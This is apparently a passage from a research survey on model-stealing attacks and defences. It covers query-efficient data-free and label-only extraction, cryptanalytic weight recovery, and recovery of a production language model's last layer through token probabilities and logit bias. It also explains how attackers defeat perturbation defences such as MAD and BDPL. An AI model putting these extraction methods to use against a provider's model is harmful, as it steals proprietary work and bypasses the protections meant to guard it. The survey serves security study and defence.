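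where $u_1,\dots,u_m$ are random directions, $\epsilon$ is a small step and $d$ is the number of values in the image. As *MEGEX* (2021) points out, each training step of the generator then needs $m+1$ queries for an image instead of one. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), so changing them one at a time would take 3,073 queries. Using fewer random directions is cheaper but gives a rougher estimate. Hard labels make the problem worse, because a tiny change to an image rarely changes the top class, and the attacker then learns nothing about how close the image is to the boundary.

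DisGUIDE, a successor, avoids most of these queries. According to *CaBaGe* (2024), which describes a later attack of the same family, DisGUIDE trains its generator on the difference between the predictions of two substitutes. The attacker owns both, so computing the gradient takes no queries. This works because when the substitutes name different classes for an image, at least one must disagree with the target. The method cannot find images on which both substitutes make the same mistake. DisGUIDE also saves old queries and their answers and reuses them in training, so that the substitutes don't forget them as the generator produces new images.

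Other attacks need even fewer queries. Wang and Luan report that IDEAL needs only one query per synthetic image. They also report that E³, an attack that uses language to guide its choice of samples, achieves similar fidelity with about 0.5% of the queries that earlier generator-based attacks needed. At that rate, 20 million queries would fall to 100,000.

Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation towards Data-free Model Stealing*, argue that several earlier generators make the wrong images. Those generators aim for images that the substitute classifies confidently, and on such images the target usually agrees, so its answer teaches the substitute little. Their own attack, QEDG, trains the generator with three terms:

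$$\mathcal{L}_G = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmony}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{diversity}}.$$

The class term keeps each image associated with an intended class. The harmony term is the variance of the substitute's probabilities across the classes, which is zero when the substitute gives every class the same probability. Minimising it pushes images towards the decision boundaries. Used alone, the harmony term would produce only images at the point where all the classes meet, so the diversity term pushes images of the same class apart and spreads them along the boundaries. QEDG also gets extra training data without extra queries. When the target and substitute agree on an image, QEDG assumes that the target would give the same label to a flipped or rotated copy, and trains the substitute on that copy.

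### How far query counts have fallen

In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues list earlier data-free attacks on CIFAR-10, most of which used 1 million to 30 million queries. The best of these attacks with soft labels reached 94.0% accuracy with 20 million queries, or 400 for every image in the target's training set. The best with hard labels reached 87.9% with 8 million.

QEDG cut the number of queries on CIFAR-10 to 30,000, but its substitute was only 43.9% accurate. That still beat the attacks Pei and colleagues compared it with, including one that reached 34.8% with a million queries. On handwritten digits, an easier task, QEDG reached 80.2% with 5,000 queries, while the best rival reached 64.4% with 20,000. These results show that QEDG uses a small number of queries more efficiently, but they don't show that 30,000 queries can now do what 20 million once did. DFME itself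 fails almost completely with so few queries. When Xiao and colleagues gave it 16,000, its substitute's fidelity was 11.2%.

Oliynyk and colleagues came closer to removing the need for large query budgets. They generated photographs of the ten classes with Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, and used active learning to choose 10,000 of them. Their substitute, a ResNet-18 that started from ImageNet weights, reached 78.5% accuracy from hard labels. One older hard-label attack in their comparison needed 20 million queries, 2,000 times as many, to reach 78.7%. Other attacks that used millions of queries often reached higher accuracy.

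Oliynyk and colleagues' attack relies on auxiliary data, although they call it data-free because the attacker holds no real photographs. Stable Diffusion was trained on an enormous collection of images, and the substitute's starting weights came from training on more than a million labelled ones. Most of the saving in queries comes from this auxiliary data, which anyone can download. Stable Diffusion can already generate images of ships, for example, whereas a DFME generator has to learn from the target's answers which inputs are useful.

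An attacker who tests a copy on generated images can overestimate its accuracy. With 10,000 queries and no active learning, a copy of the most accurate of the three targets scored 97.4% on the attacker's own generated test images but 70.5% on real CIFAR-10 photographs, because the generated images were too easy. Attackers who used real photographs from a harder dataset underestimated their copies.

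### Selection against data

*Attackers Can Do Better* allows a direct comparison of input sources and ways of choosing inputs. Its 180 attacks combine three kinds of substitute, three input sources, five query budgets and four selection methods, all with hard labels. The inputs came from CIFAR-10 itself, CINIC-10 (a harder dataset with the same ten classes) or Stable Diffusion. The table gives the accuracy of a pretrained ResNet-18 substitute that used randomly chosen inputs to copy a target that was 93.6% accurate.

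| Source of inputs | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 45,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.3% | 92.0% | 95.3% |
| CINIC-10 | 71.3% | 84.8% | 89.4% |
| Stable Diffusion | 66.1% | 73.7% | 77.1% |

A thousand images from the target's own dataset produced a better copy than 45,000 generated ones. At 10,000 queries, the best and worst image sources differed by 18 points. Active learning added about 5 points to the attack with generated images at 10,000 queries, and less at 20,000. At 1,000 and 5,000 queries it sometimes made the copy worse, perhaps because the first substitute had been trained on too little data to rank the remaining inputs well.

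Pretrained weights had a large effect too. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 queries, a small network that started from random weights reached 50.4%, against 82.3% for the pretrained ResNet-18. With 45,000 queries, the gap was only 5 percentage points. The two networks also differ in design, so pretraining may not explain the whole gap. But pretraining also helped in the Caltech256 result described earlier, which compared the same network with and without pretrained weights.

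Knowing the target's architecture helped less than many papers assume. With 1,000 queries, a ResNet-18 copied a ResNet-34 better than another ResNet-34 did. Oliynyk and colleagues recommend choosing a substitute model that suits the difficulty and quantity of the attacker's data, rather than one that matches the target.

Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, studied the same question by varying how much of the target's training data the attacker already had, from none to all of it. They tested attacks on CIFAR-10 and MNLI, a task of classifying how two sentences relate. The basic attacker sent only this in-distribution data. Other attackers also sent random inputs, unrelated images or text, or inputs generated by DFME. Each attacker could send as many queries as there were examples in the target's training set, except the DFME attacker, which could send 20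 million.

With 10% of the CIFAR-10 training data and nothing else, the basic attacker reached 79.2% accuracy, compared with the target's 95.5%. With half of the data, it reached 92.1%. Extra out-of-distribution queries helped a lot when the attacker had only 1% of the training data, but added at most 1.4 points when it had half.

To explain why unrelated inputs help, Shafran and colleagues suggest imagining a classifier that separates two classes with a straight line. An attacker can copy the line from any two points on it, even if the owner cares only about the middle section. If the owner adds a bend at each end, outside that section, an attacker who doesn't know which section matters has to learn the bends too, which takes six points. Further bends raise the number to ten, although the middle section hasn't changed.

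A test of this on real models used a target that gave its normal answer when confident and a consistent but fake answer otherwise. Attackers with little in-distribution data lost most of the benefit of their extra queries, and their accuracy fell close to that of the basic attacker, which had sent none, and in some cases below it. DFME also did worse, despite its 20 million queries. The effect was weaker for some of the text attacks, because ordinary sentences from Wikipedia resemble those in MNLI. So out-of-distribution queries work when the target's behaviour on them reveals something about its behaviour on normal inputs, and a defender can sometimes remove that connection.

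The in-distribution data in this study came from the target's own training set, which a thief would rarely have, but an experiment by Xiao and colleagues suggests that this makes little difference. They trained a target on half of CIFAR-10 and ran ActiveThief with either that half or the other half as the pool. Fidelity was 92.3% with the training images and 90.3% with new images from the same dataset. The attacker needs data similar to the training set, which may be much easier to get than the training set itself.

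### Does a well-supplied attacker need the target?

If model stealing depends on good data, perhaps an attacker who has that data should train a model directly instead. Shafran and colleagues compared substitutes trained on the target's soft labels, its hard labels and the true labels that came with the data. With in-distribution inputs, all three learned at about the same speed and reached nearly the same accuracy, so the target supplied labels but little extra information about how to solve the task.

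They conclude that papers often exaggerate the practical threat, and support this by comparing the cost of queries with the cost of labelling data. Labelling all 60,000 images in CIFAR-10 would cost about \$2,400. An attacker who uses 20 million queries saves money only if each query costs less than \$0.00012, whereas one who sends 3,000 in-distribution images breaks even at 80 cents each. But 80 cents is too high a threshold for an attacker who already has those 3,000 images, because people could label them for 4 cents each at the same labelling price. Querying the target would then save money only if it charges less than 4 cents per image.

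High fidelity doesn't prove copying either, because two accurate models agree most of the time without it. One target in *Attackers Can Do Better* is 93.6% accurate. If someone independently trained a model with 95.3% accuracy on the same task, both models would be right on at least 88.9% of the test images, so fidelity would be at least 88.9%. The best copy of the target reached 93.5% fidelity. It matched 98% of the target's correct answers but only 21% of its mistakes, where copying would show most clearly.

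The objection is strong for tasks like CIFAR-10, where photographs are free and anyone can label them. It is weaker where labels need an expert. Shafran and colleagues give medical data as an example, and a target that returns a diagnosis for a few cents would be much cheaper than an expert. Their study measures only accuracy, so it doesn't cover an attacker who wants to prepare adversarial examples against a particular target. It also deals with classifiers, whose answers contain little beyond the label, so the finding that an answer is no more useful than a label may not carry over to models that return long texts.

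### Which defence assumptions give way

Selective defences give wrong answers to unusual queries, on the assumption that thieves send out-of-distribution inputs. *MisGUIDE* (2024) describes one built for data-free attacks. The approach is reasonable against a DFME generator, which builds images from random noise, and Shafran and colleagues' experiment with fake answers suggests that it can work. It is much less promising against real photographs of the right classes, and probably against realistic generated ones. Oliynyk and colleagues argue that a monitor shouldn't flag any of their three kinds of input, because it would then flag ordinary customers too, but they didn't run a monitor to check. Even unrelated public photographs can get past a monitor that looks for unnatural queries, as Pal and colleagues report ActiveThief did with PRADA.

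Query limits and per-query prices protect a model only if stealing it takes many queries. A cap of 50,000 would stop an attack that needs 20 million but not one that needs 10,000. A monitor that blocks a client after 100 queries would still stop nearly all of the attacks above, if it identifies the client as a thief and the thief has only one account.

Training the target from scratch was meant to deny the attacker a shared starting point. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, a pretrained ResNet-34 substitute copied a target trained from scratch with 93.5% fidelity, and a pretrained target with 96.8%. So the precaution may lower fidelity slightly, but it doesn't prevent theft. When the substitute started from random weights and used generated images, fidelity was higher for the target trained from scratch (68%) than for the pretrained one (51%).

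Oliynyk and colleagues also tested two defences that change the target's labels, one by adding noise to the inputs and the other by classifying a region around each input. They let each defence change only about 1% of the labels, to avoid harming customers, and in most cases the substitute's accuracy fell by no more than 1 point. They conclude that no current preventive defence can stop attacks that use only labels. Testing two defences at one mild setting is not enough to support such a broad claim, and a provider willing to change more labels might get more protection.

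Shafran and colleagues argue more generally that if every query an attacker sends comes from the same distribution as honest customers' queries, a defence can withhold useful answers from the attacker only by making the model worse on the inputs that customers send.

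## Does returning less information still protect a model?

The simplest defences return less information without changing the model. A provider can round the probabilities, return only the few most likely classes, or give only the hard label. With a language model, the provider can withhold token probabilities. These measures cost almost nothing to run and never mislead customers, because the information that remains is still true.

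### Solving for the weights

Logistic regression, a common model for yes-or-no decisions, shows most clearly why exact scores are dangerous. It takes an input of $d$ numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant $\beta$ and turns the total into a probability:

$$f(x) = \sigma(w\cdot x + \beta), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Anyone can reverse the last step, because $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ turns a probability $p$ back into the total. Each exact probability therefore gives the attacker one linear equation in $d+1$ unknowns (the $d$ weights and the constant), so $d+1$ independent queries are enough to solve for them.

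A lender's model might have two inputs, with weights of 1.2 and −0.8, and a constant of 0.5. The attacker knows none of these numbers and sends three queries.

| Input | Probability returned | $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.5 | $\beta = 0.5$ |
| (1, 0) | 0.8455 | 1.7 | $w_1 + \beta = 1.7$ |
| (0, 1) | 0.4256 | −0.3 | $w_2 + \beta = -0.3$ |

Subtracting the first equation from the other two gives the weights, and the attacker now has the lender's model itself, not an approximation.

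Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, ran this attack on logistic regressions trained on public datasets. It took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the targets on every input tested. At Google's minimum price then of 50 cents per 1,000 queries, each theft would have cost less than ten cents. The number of queries depends on how many features the model takes as input, not on how much data it was trained on.

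For models with more than two classes, or with a hidden layer, the equations are no longer linear, but the attacker can still solve them approximately by adjusting the copy's weights until its probabilities match the target's. For a small neural network with 2,225 parameters, 11,125 queries produced a copy that agreed with the target on 99.96% of test inputs. Tramèr and colleagues also attacked models they had trained on Amazon's commercial service, where a ten-class digit classifier took 650 queries and 70 seconds to copy. The service accepted inputs with missing entries and treated those entries as zero, which helped them with other models because an attacker could fill in one feature at a time and see its effect.

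### Rounding the scores

If the lender rounds its probabilities to two decimal places, the attacker receives 0.62, 0.85 and 0.43. Solving the same equations gives weights of 1.25 and −0.77 and a constant of 0.49. These values are slightly wrong, but the copy would make the same decision as the original for nearly all applicants.

Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding confidence scores to four or five decimal places had no effect on their attack against multi-class regressions. BigML, one of the services they studied, already rounded to five. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attack, but it still did far better than an attack that saw only labels.

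Rounding was more effective for decision trees, which apply a series of tests to the input and end at one of many leaves, each with its own label and confidence score. The attack on trees changes one feature at a time and watches for a change in the score, whose exact value identifies the leaf. When rounding gives several leaves the same score, the attacker can't tell them apart. Rounding to three or four decimal places severely damaged the attack on most of the trees tested, but two trees needed rounding to two places. Rounding confidence scores did not protect regression trees, which predict a number instead of a class, because that number was different in every leaf of the trees tested.

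### Returning only the label

With hard labels, the lender's model returns only "approve" or "refuse". The attacker can no longer get an equation from a single query, but can search for the boundary between the two labels. The model approves (0, 0) and refuses (0, 1), so the boundary crosses the line between them. Querying the midpoint shows which half contains the crossing, and ten such steps locate it to within about 0.001, at (0, 0.625). A second search, between (0, 1) and (1, 1), finds another crossing at (0.25, 1). Two points determine a straight line, so after about 23 queries the attacker can reproduce almost every decision. The probabilities remain hidden, because doubling both weights and the constant would change them without changing any label.

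Lowd and Meek's 2005 attack works this way for linear models with any number of input features. It doesn't apply to models with several classes, so Tramèr and colleagues used active learning for those, sending the inputs for which the copy's predictions were least certain. The table gives their average query counts and the costs at the 50-cent price.

| Target | With scores | With labels only |
|---|---|---|
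| Two-class logistic regression | 41 queries (\$0.02) | 2,050 queries (\$1) |
| Multi-class logistic regression | 260 queries (\$0.13) | 26,000 queries (\$13) |
| Neural network with 20 hidden neurons | 5,410 queries (\$2.70) | 108,200 queries (\$54) |

Hiding the scores made theft 20 to 100 times as expensive, but still cheap. An attacker who accepted a slightly worse copy could pay even less, because an average of 827 queries produced one that matched a two-class regression on more than 99% of inputs. The neural network was the hardest to copy. Even after 108,200 queries, the copy disagreed with it on almost 1% of test inputs, and Tramèr and colleagues doubted that a more expensive attack would save money compared with paying for the service.

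### Getting the second class back

Attackers don't expect to solve for the weights of a large image classifier, so they train a substitute on its labels. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues report that all six earlier papers comparing labels with probabilities found that attackers did better with probabilities. *Black-Box Dissector* (2021) reports that returning only the top label reduced the accuracy of earlier attacks on CIFAR-10 by as much as 30.5%. Returning only the few most likely classes had a smaller effect, which grew as fewer classes were returned.

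When a model returns only a hard label, the attacker loses the probabilities of the other classes. For one photograph, a bird classifier gave "Anna hummingbird" a probability of 0.136 and "common yellowthroat" 0.117. The hard label contains only the hummingbird, although the two probabilities were close and the classifier was responding to different parts of the picture.

*Black-Box Dissector* recovers some of this information by covering part of the photograph. The attacker first trains a substitute on ordinary labelled images, then uses Grad-CAM to find which region of an image most influences the substitute's top class. Working on their own computer, the attacker tries filling different rectangles in that region with random pixels and keeps the version that most reduces the substitute's confidence in the original label. The attacker then sends the most promising altered images to the target.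 If the target now returns "yellowthroat", the attacker has learned the target's second-ranked label. If it still returns "hummingbird", the substitute was relying on the wrong part of the picture, and training it on both the original and altered images helps to correct this.

The attack also counters overfitting, which is worse with hard labels. It takes images that the target has never labelled, makes several copies of each with random parts covered, and averages the substitute's own probabilities over the copies. The substitute then trains further on these averages as soft labels, which requires no extra queries to the target.

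With up to 30,000 queries, the substitutes reached between 43.0% and 90.6% accuracy on four tasks, compared with 77.1% to 96.5% for the targets. The largest improvement over earlier attacks was 8.3%, much smaller than the largest loss caused by hard labels, so the method probably recovers only part of the missing information. A substitute with 43.0% accuracy is also a poor copy of any of the targets.

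Better data can do more than clever queries to make up for missing probabilities. Both experiments in *Black-Box Dissector* used general photographs from ImageNet, most of them unrelated to the target's task. Shafran and colleagues gave their attackers in-distribution images and found almost no difference between hard and soft labels. A single label means little for a photograph that belongs to none of the target's classes, so the probabilities carry most of the useful information, but the label "cat" is enough for a clear photograph of a cat.

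### Stealing a graph network with 100 labels

A graph neural network classifies items using their own features and the links between them. It might sort research papers by topic using their text and citations. In *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models*, Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) copied one with 91% accuracy on a test set called Physics, using 100 queries that returned only labels. The best previous attack needed about 5,000 queries to reach the same accuracy, and also needed the target to return its internal vectors.

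The saving comes from building most of the copy without the target. A graph network has an encoder, which turns each item and its neighbourhood into a vector, and a small final part, which turns the vector into a class. When the target has to classify new items outside its original graph, the attacker uses an encoder with random weights. This can work because combining each item's features with those of its neighbours produces useful vectors even without training. In earlier research, a random encoder with a trained final part reached 93.3% accuracy on a graph from the website Reddit, compared with 94.0% for a trained encoder. When all the items belong to one fixed graph, random encoders do worse, so the attacker first trains an encoder on the unlabelled graph.

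The attacker then sorts the vectors into 100 clusters, sends one representative item from each to avoid near-duplicates, and trains only the final part on the answers.

Hard labels and a strict query limit together failed to protect this target, but the attacker had an unlabelled graph from the same dataset as the target's training data. With that graph, the attacker lacked only 100 labels, so the attack matters mainly where labels are expensive.

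### Recovering a network's weights from its labels

Cryptographers have been working on a more ambitious attack, which recovers a network's actual weights from hard labels. It works on networks made of ReLU neurons. Each of these adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. As long as no neuron switches between on and off, the network is linear and the boundary between two classes is flat. Where a neuron switches, the boundary usually bends. The attack uses these bends:

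1. Find two inputs with different labels and repeatedly halve the distance between them until reaching the boundary.
2. Walk along the boundary until it bends, and measure which way it faces on each side of the bend.
3. Group the bends caused by the same neuron and solve for the direction of its weights.
4. Work out on which side of the bend the neuron is on.
5. Move to the next layer, using the recovered weights to calculate its inputs.

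The third step uses a simple relation. Let $n_-$ and $n_+$ be the normals to the boundary (vectors at right angles to it) on the two sides of a bend, and $a$ the weight vector of a first-layer neuron. Then

$$n_+ - n_- = \gamma a$$

for some number $\gamma$, as Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, show. Labels reveal the directions of the normals but not their lengths, so the attacker can't simply subtract one from the other. A single bend shows only that $a$ lies in the plane containing both normals. Another bend from the same neuron usually gives a different plane, and $a$ lies along the line where the two planes meet.

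In 2025 Carlini and colleagues published an attack of this kind and argued that its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the network, but their experiments used internal access to the target for some of the hardest steps. In *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) grouped 2,000 bends in about a minute, which they estimate would have taken 847 hours with the earlier method. They then recovered the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small classic image network, in under 13 hours with labels alone. This took about 2.1 billion queries, or roughly 800,000 for each weight in those layers, compared with one query per weight for logistic regression with exact scores.

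Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, carried out the first complete attack on trained deep networks without any internal access. Their main advance was in the fourth step. A neuron influences the boundary's direction only when it is on, so the normal on the side where it is on tends to line up more closely with the neuron's weights. Comparing the two normals over about 50 bends usually shows which side that is. The attacker can reuse bends already collected, so the comparison needs no further queries. The attack recovered every neuron except those that were off for at least 99% of random inputs. The copies gave the same label as the targets on 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 random inputs.

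Those inputs were noise, and a neuron that is nearly always off for noise could still matter for real images. The target networks were also tiny, with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each and about 14,000 weights. They classified handwritten digits or small pictures of clothing, and anyone could train one in minutes on public data. The four-layer networks took about 5.3 billion queries and the six-layer ones about 106 billion, which would cost \$2.7 million and \$53 million at Google's 2016 price.

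### How far weight recovery can go

The attack by Ito and colleagues assumes the target is a fully connected ReLU network whose layout the attacker knows. It also assumes the target computes with high precision and accepts any real numbers as input. An API that takes only ordinary image files, with 256 possible values for each colour of a pixel, would prevent the attack's tiny steps along the boundary.

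Attackers may have less need to know a model's architecture in advance than they used to. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, found that the recovered weights of a convolutional network reveal its architecture. Each convolutional neuron takes input from only a small patch of the image, so its weights are zero everywhere else. The size of the patch shows the filter size, and the distances between patches show how far the filter moves at each step. The method worked with hard labels as well as raw scores and recovered the architecture of every model tested, though these had only two or three convolutional layers.

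Depth is harder for attackers to overcome. A neuron that is always on never switches, so it causes no bends and the attacker can't recover its weights directly. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) reports neurons in 20-layer networks whose chance of switching fell exponentially with depth. Missing even one of them introduces errors into the layers that follow. The paper's partial remedy is to infer the combined effect of such neurons from bends in the next layer. The resulting copy behaves like the target as long as those neurons stay on.

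Attempts to recover weights still do poorly on harder tasks. Biswas and colleagues attacked two fully connected CIFAR-10 networks with help that a real attacker wouldn't have, including access to gradients and some of the true weights. Their copies agreed with the targets on only 56% and 58% of inputs. Attackers can in principle recover a network's weights from hard labels, but they still can't do so for any network large enough to be worth stealing, so a thief would do better to train a substitute.

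### Token probabilities and the last layer of a language model

Attacks on commercial language models, by contrast, have recovered real weights from exposed scores. A language model's last layer turns an internal vector $u$ into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The logits are $z = Wu$, where $W$ has a row for each token and a column for each entry of $u$. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and $u$ has only 1,000 entries, every list of 50,000 logits is a linear combination of the same 1,000 columns of $W$.

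An attacker can collect the list of logits a model returns for each of many prompts and count how many of these lists are linearly independent. If the model's width is 1,000, the count stops growing at 1,000, which reveals the width. The attacker can then use standard linear algebra to break the lists down into 1,000 basic ones, which give the weights of the last layer up to an unknown change of coordinates. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) recovered the last layer of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for under \$20.

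Commercial APIs did not return 50,000 logits at a time, but some returned the probabilities of the top few tokens and offered a setting called logit bias, which lets customers make chosen tokens more or less likely. The attacker adds the same large bias $B$ to a handful of tokens, one of which serves as a reference $r$. This pushes them all to the top of the list, where the API reports their probabilities. For any other token $i$ among them,

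$$\ln p_i - \ln p_r = (z_i + B) - (z_r + B) = z_i - z_r.$$

Repeating this with other tokens gives the whole list of logits relative to the reference. Withholding only the probabilities would not stop the attack. If the model always outputs its top token, the attacker can raise the bias on another token until the model outputs it instead. The smallest bias that works equals the gap between the two tokens' logits. The same kind of search finds the boundary of the lender's model, and it again needs more queries.

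The paper therefore suggests removing logit bias, or replacing it with a list of tokens that the model must not use. Either change would inconvenience customers who use the setting to control a model's output. Another proposal is to add random numbers to the internal vector so that the model seems wider than it is. A more thorough fix would split the last layer into two layers with a nonlinear step between them, but this would make the model less efficient. OpenAI and Google both responded to the attack by changing their APIs to make it harder.

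Removing both the probabilities and the bias setting stops attackers from extracting the last layer this way and from using soft labels to distill the model. This protection is useful, but the last layer is a small part of a language model and is no use alone. Attackers can still train on the text of the answers, which most distillation uses. Providers can restrict the text in the same way by replacing reasoning traces with summaries.

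### A higher price is not the same as prevention

A label is the least that a classifier can return and still be useful. Biswas and colleagues note that one label from $K$ classes carries at most $\log_2 K$ bits, which is about 3.3 bits for ten classes. Ten thousand labels therefore carry at most about 33,000 bits, or four kilobytes. With that many labels for images from CIFAR-10 itself, Oliynyk and colleagues' pretrained substitute came within two percentage points of its target's accuracy. Returning less information can't prevent that kind of copying, because the attacker needs so little from the target.

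Returning less information can still help when combined with a query limit, because it can raise the number of queries needed to steal a model. A limit of 1,000 queries per customer would not protect a multi-class logistic regression that returns exact scores, because stealing it takes about 260. If the same model returned only labels, stealing it would take about 26,000 queries, more than the limit allows one customer.

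## Can attackers undo deliberately altered predictions?

Output perturbation returns deliberately false probabilities, unlike rounding, which keeps them roughly true. The provider can't distort them too much without harming customers, and attackers can process the answers however they like before training on them. In most published tests, attackers have recovered much of the accuracy that these defences took away, often by ignoring the probabilities and training only on the predicted label.

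### How the defences alter an answer

Lee, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations*, proposed reverse sigmoid, which replaces each probability $y_j$ with

$$\tilde y_j = \alpha\Big(y_j - \beta\big(s(\gamma\, s^{-1}(y_j)) - \tfrac12\big)\Big), \qquad s(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Here $\beta$ sets the strength of the distortion, $\gamma$ sets its shape, and $\alpha$ rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The distortion lowers high probabilities and raises low ones, but the top class nearly always stays the same. On CIFAR-10, the defence lowered the target's accuracy from 75% to 73%. A substitute trained on 19,200 altered answers agreed with the target on 40% of inputs, compared with 82% without the defence.

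Reverse sigmoid applies the same curve to every answer. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Prediction Poisoning*, instead calculate a separate distortion for each query. Their defence, Maximising Angular Deviation (MAD), uses the fact that a soft label $y$ pushes the substitute's parameters in the direction $G^\top y$ during training, where row $k$ of the matrix $G$ is the gradient of the substitute's log-probability for class $k$. MAD chooses the altered answer $\tilde y$ that turns this push the most:

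$$\max_{\tilde y}\ \left\lVert \frac{G^{\top}\tilde y}{\lVert G^{\top}\tilde y\rVert} - \frac{G^{\top}y}{\lVert G^{\top}y\rVert}\right\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert \tilde y - y\rVert_1 \le \epsilon.$$

The altered answer must still be a valid list of probabilities, and $\epsilon$ limits the total change. The provider can't see the attacker's substitute model, so it computes $G$ on a stand-in network with random weights. It then tries moving the answer towards each class in turn, picks the class that most changes the direction of the training update, and moves as far as $\epsilon$ allows. A variant called MAD-argmax never changes the top class.

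Against Knockoff Nets with 50,000 queries, MAD reduced the substitute's accuracy on MNIST from 99.1% to 69.8%, while the target lost less than 1 point. On CUB200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, it reduced the substitute's accuracy from 65.1% to 41.9% and the target's by 2 points. At a practical setting on CIFAR-10, MAD changed the direction of the substitute's training updates by only about 25 degrees on average, even when Orekondy and colleagues gave it the substitute's exact weights. Updates that are 25 degrees off still move the substitute mostly in the right direction, so it keeps learning, but more slowly.

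MAD is slow because computing $G$ takes a separate calculation for every class, and its pushes on different queries can cancel out. Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022), in *How to Steer Your Adversary*, address both problems with GRAD², which pushes the substitute in a chosen direction $z$:

$$\max_{\tilde y}\ \langle G^{\top}\tilde y,\ z\rangle \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert \tilde y - y\rVert_1 \le \epsilon.$$

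The quantity to maximise is $\tilde y\cdot(Gz)$, where each class's value is its entry in $Gz$. The best answer moves $\epsilon/2$ of the probability from the classes with the lowest values to the class with the highest. Suppose the true answer is 0.70 for cat, 0.25 for dog and 0.05 for ship, the values are −1, 2 and 0.5, and $\epsilon$ is 0.4. GRAD² then moves 0.2 from cat to dog and returns 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05. Finding the values takes about as long as three extra runs of the stand-in network, regardless of the number of classes. GRAD² uses the same $z$ for every query, with all entries equal to 1, so the effects of the altered answers add up.

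In one CIFAR-10 test, the attacker used ImageNet photographs of the right classes. GRAD² raised the substitute's error from 9.0% to 16.4% while adding 1 point to the target's own error. MAD raised the substitute's error to 12.6% with the same increase in the target's error. These defences harm customers who use the probabilities more than this comparison shows. When GRAD² was limited to changing the probabilities by a total of 0.2 per answer on average, the substitute's error rose only to 10.1%.

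A defence for two-class models, the boundary differentially private layer (BDPL), adds noise only near the decision boundary. Zheng and colleagues, who proposed it, wanted answers to inputs in this zone to be almost indistinguishable from one another. The defended model returns

$$\tilde f(x)=\begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is farther than } \delta \text{ from the boundary},\\ f(x), \text{ flipped with probability } p, & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

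According to *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (2022), the original experiments used $\delta = 0.125$ and a flipping probability of 0.48, so answers in the zone were nearly random. An attacker who searches for the boundary by repeatedly halving the distance between two inputs therefore gets unreliable answers near the boundary, where the search needs to be precise.

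### Averaging away the noise

An attacker can average out random noise if the provider draws it afresh for every query. Suppose the true probability of cat is 0.70 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. A single answer could easily be 0.5 or 0.9. If the attacker sends the same photograph $n$ times and averages the answers, the standard deviation falls to $0.2/\sqrt{n}$. With 100 answers it is 0.02, and the average lies between 0.66 and 0.74 about 95% of the time. However, this takes many more queries, a million for 10,000 photographs.

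The provider can stop this by drawing the noise once for each input and storing the answer. If the first answer is 0.53, the next 99 answers to the same input are also 0.53, so averaging them doesn't remove the noise.

BDPL is open to the same attack if it draws new noise each time a query is repeated. Each answer in the noisy zone is right with probability 0.52, so a majority vote over 2,500 repeats is right about 98% of the time. Oliynyk and colleagues report in their 2023 survey that the query-flooding parameter duplication attack broke BDPL. *Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning* (2023) adds that BDPL fails against a newer extraction attack if it does not cache its answers.

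*Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* (2020) notes that extraction rates in BDPL's own experiments came close to 90% when the attacker sent many queries. It also criticises BDPL's designers for not working out how to set the privacy budget, which determines how much noise to add. In differential privacy, the budgets of independent answers add up, so each repeated query weakens the guarantee. The paper's own defence, MDP, combines the noise with a monitor. *Mitigating Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack on Regression Models with High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism* (2020) describes a related defence for regression models that changes the privacy budget over time. Both defences address query flooding, not the trained recovery networks described below.

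An attacker can try to get around stored answers by cropping, flipping or rotating the photograph. Each version gets new noise but roughly the same true answer, so averaging the answers can reduce the noise. This doesn't help if the defence distorts every version in the same way. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested the method on CUB200 in *QUEEN*. When the defence added random noise, averaging over altered photographs raised the substitute's accuracy from 71.5% to 75.9%. Against MAD, which has no randomness to remove, accuracy stayed at about 67%. Orekondy and colleagues had also found that neither repeated nor altered queries defeated MAD.

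### Keeping only the label

If a defence never changes the top class, the attacker can discard the altered probabilities and train on the label. Lee and colleagues recognised that no such defence can prevent this, and designed reverse sigmoid to leave attackers no better option. In their CIFAR-10 test, training on labels raised agreement with the target from 40% to 78%, compared with 82% for an undefended target, so it recovered about 90% of the lost agreement. However, the attacker needed 19,200 queries to reach a level that took 4,800 with unaltered probabilities. The provider could have imposed the same fourfold increase by returning only labels, although customers would then have had no probabilities.

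MAD-argmax has the same weakness, and Orekondy and colleagues found that training on labels could restore all of the substitute's original accuracy. The full version of MAD sometimes changes the top class, so some of the labels are wrong too. It still lowered accuracy by 9 points for a CIFAR-10 substitute trained on labels.

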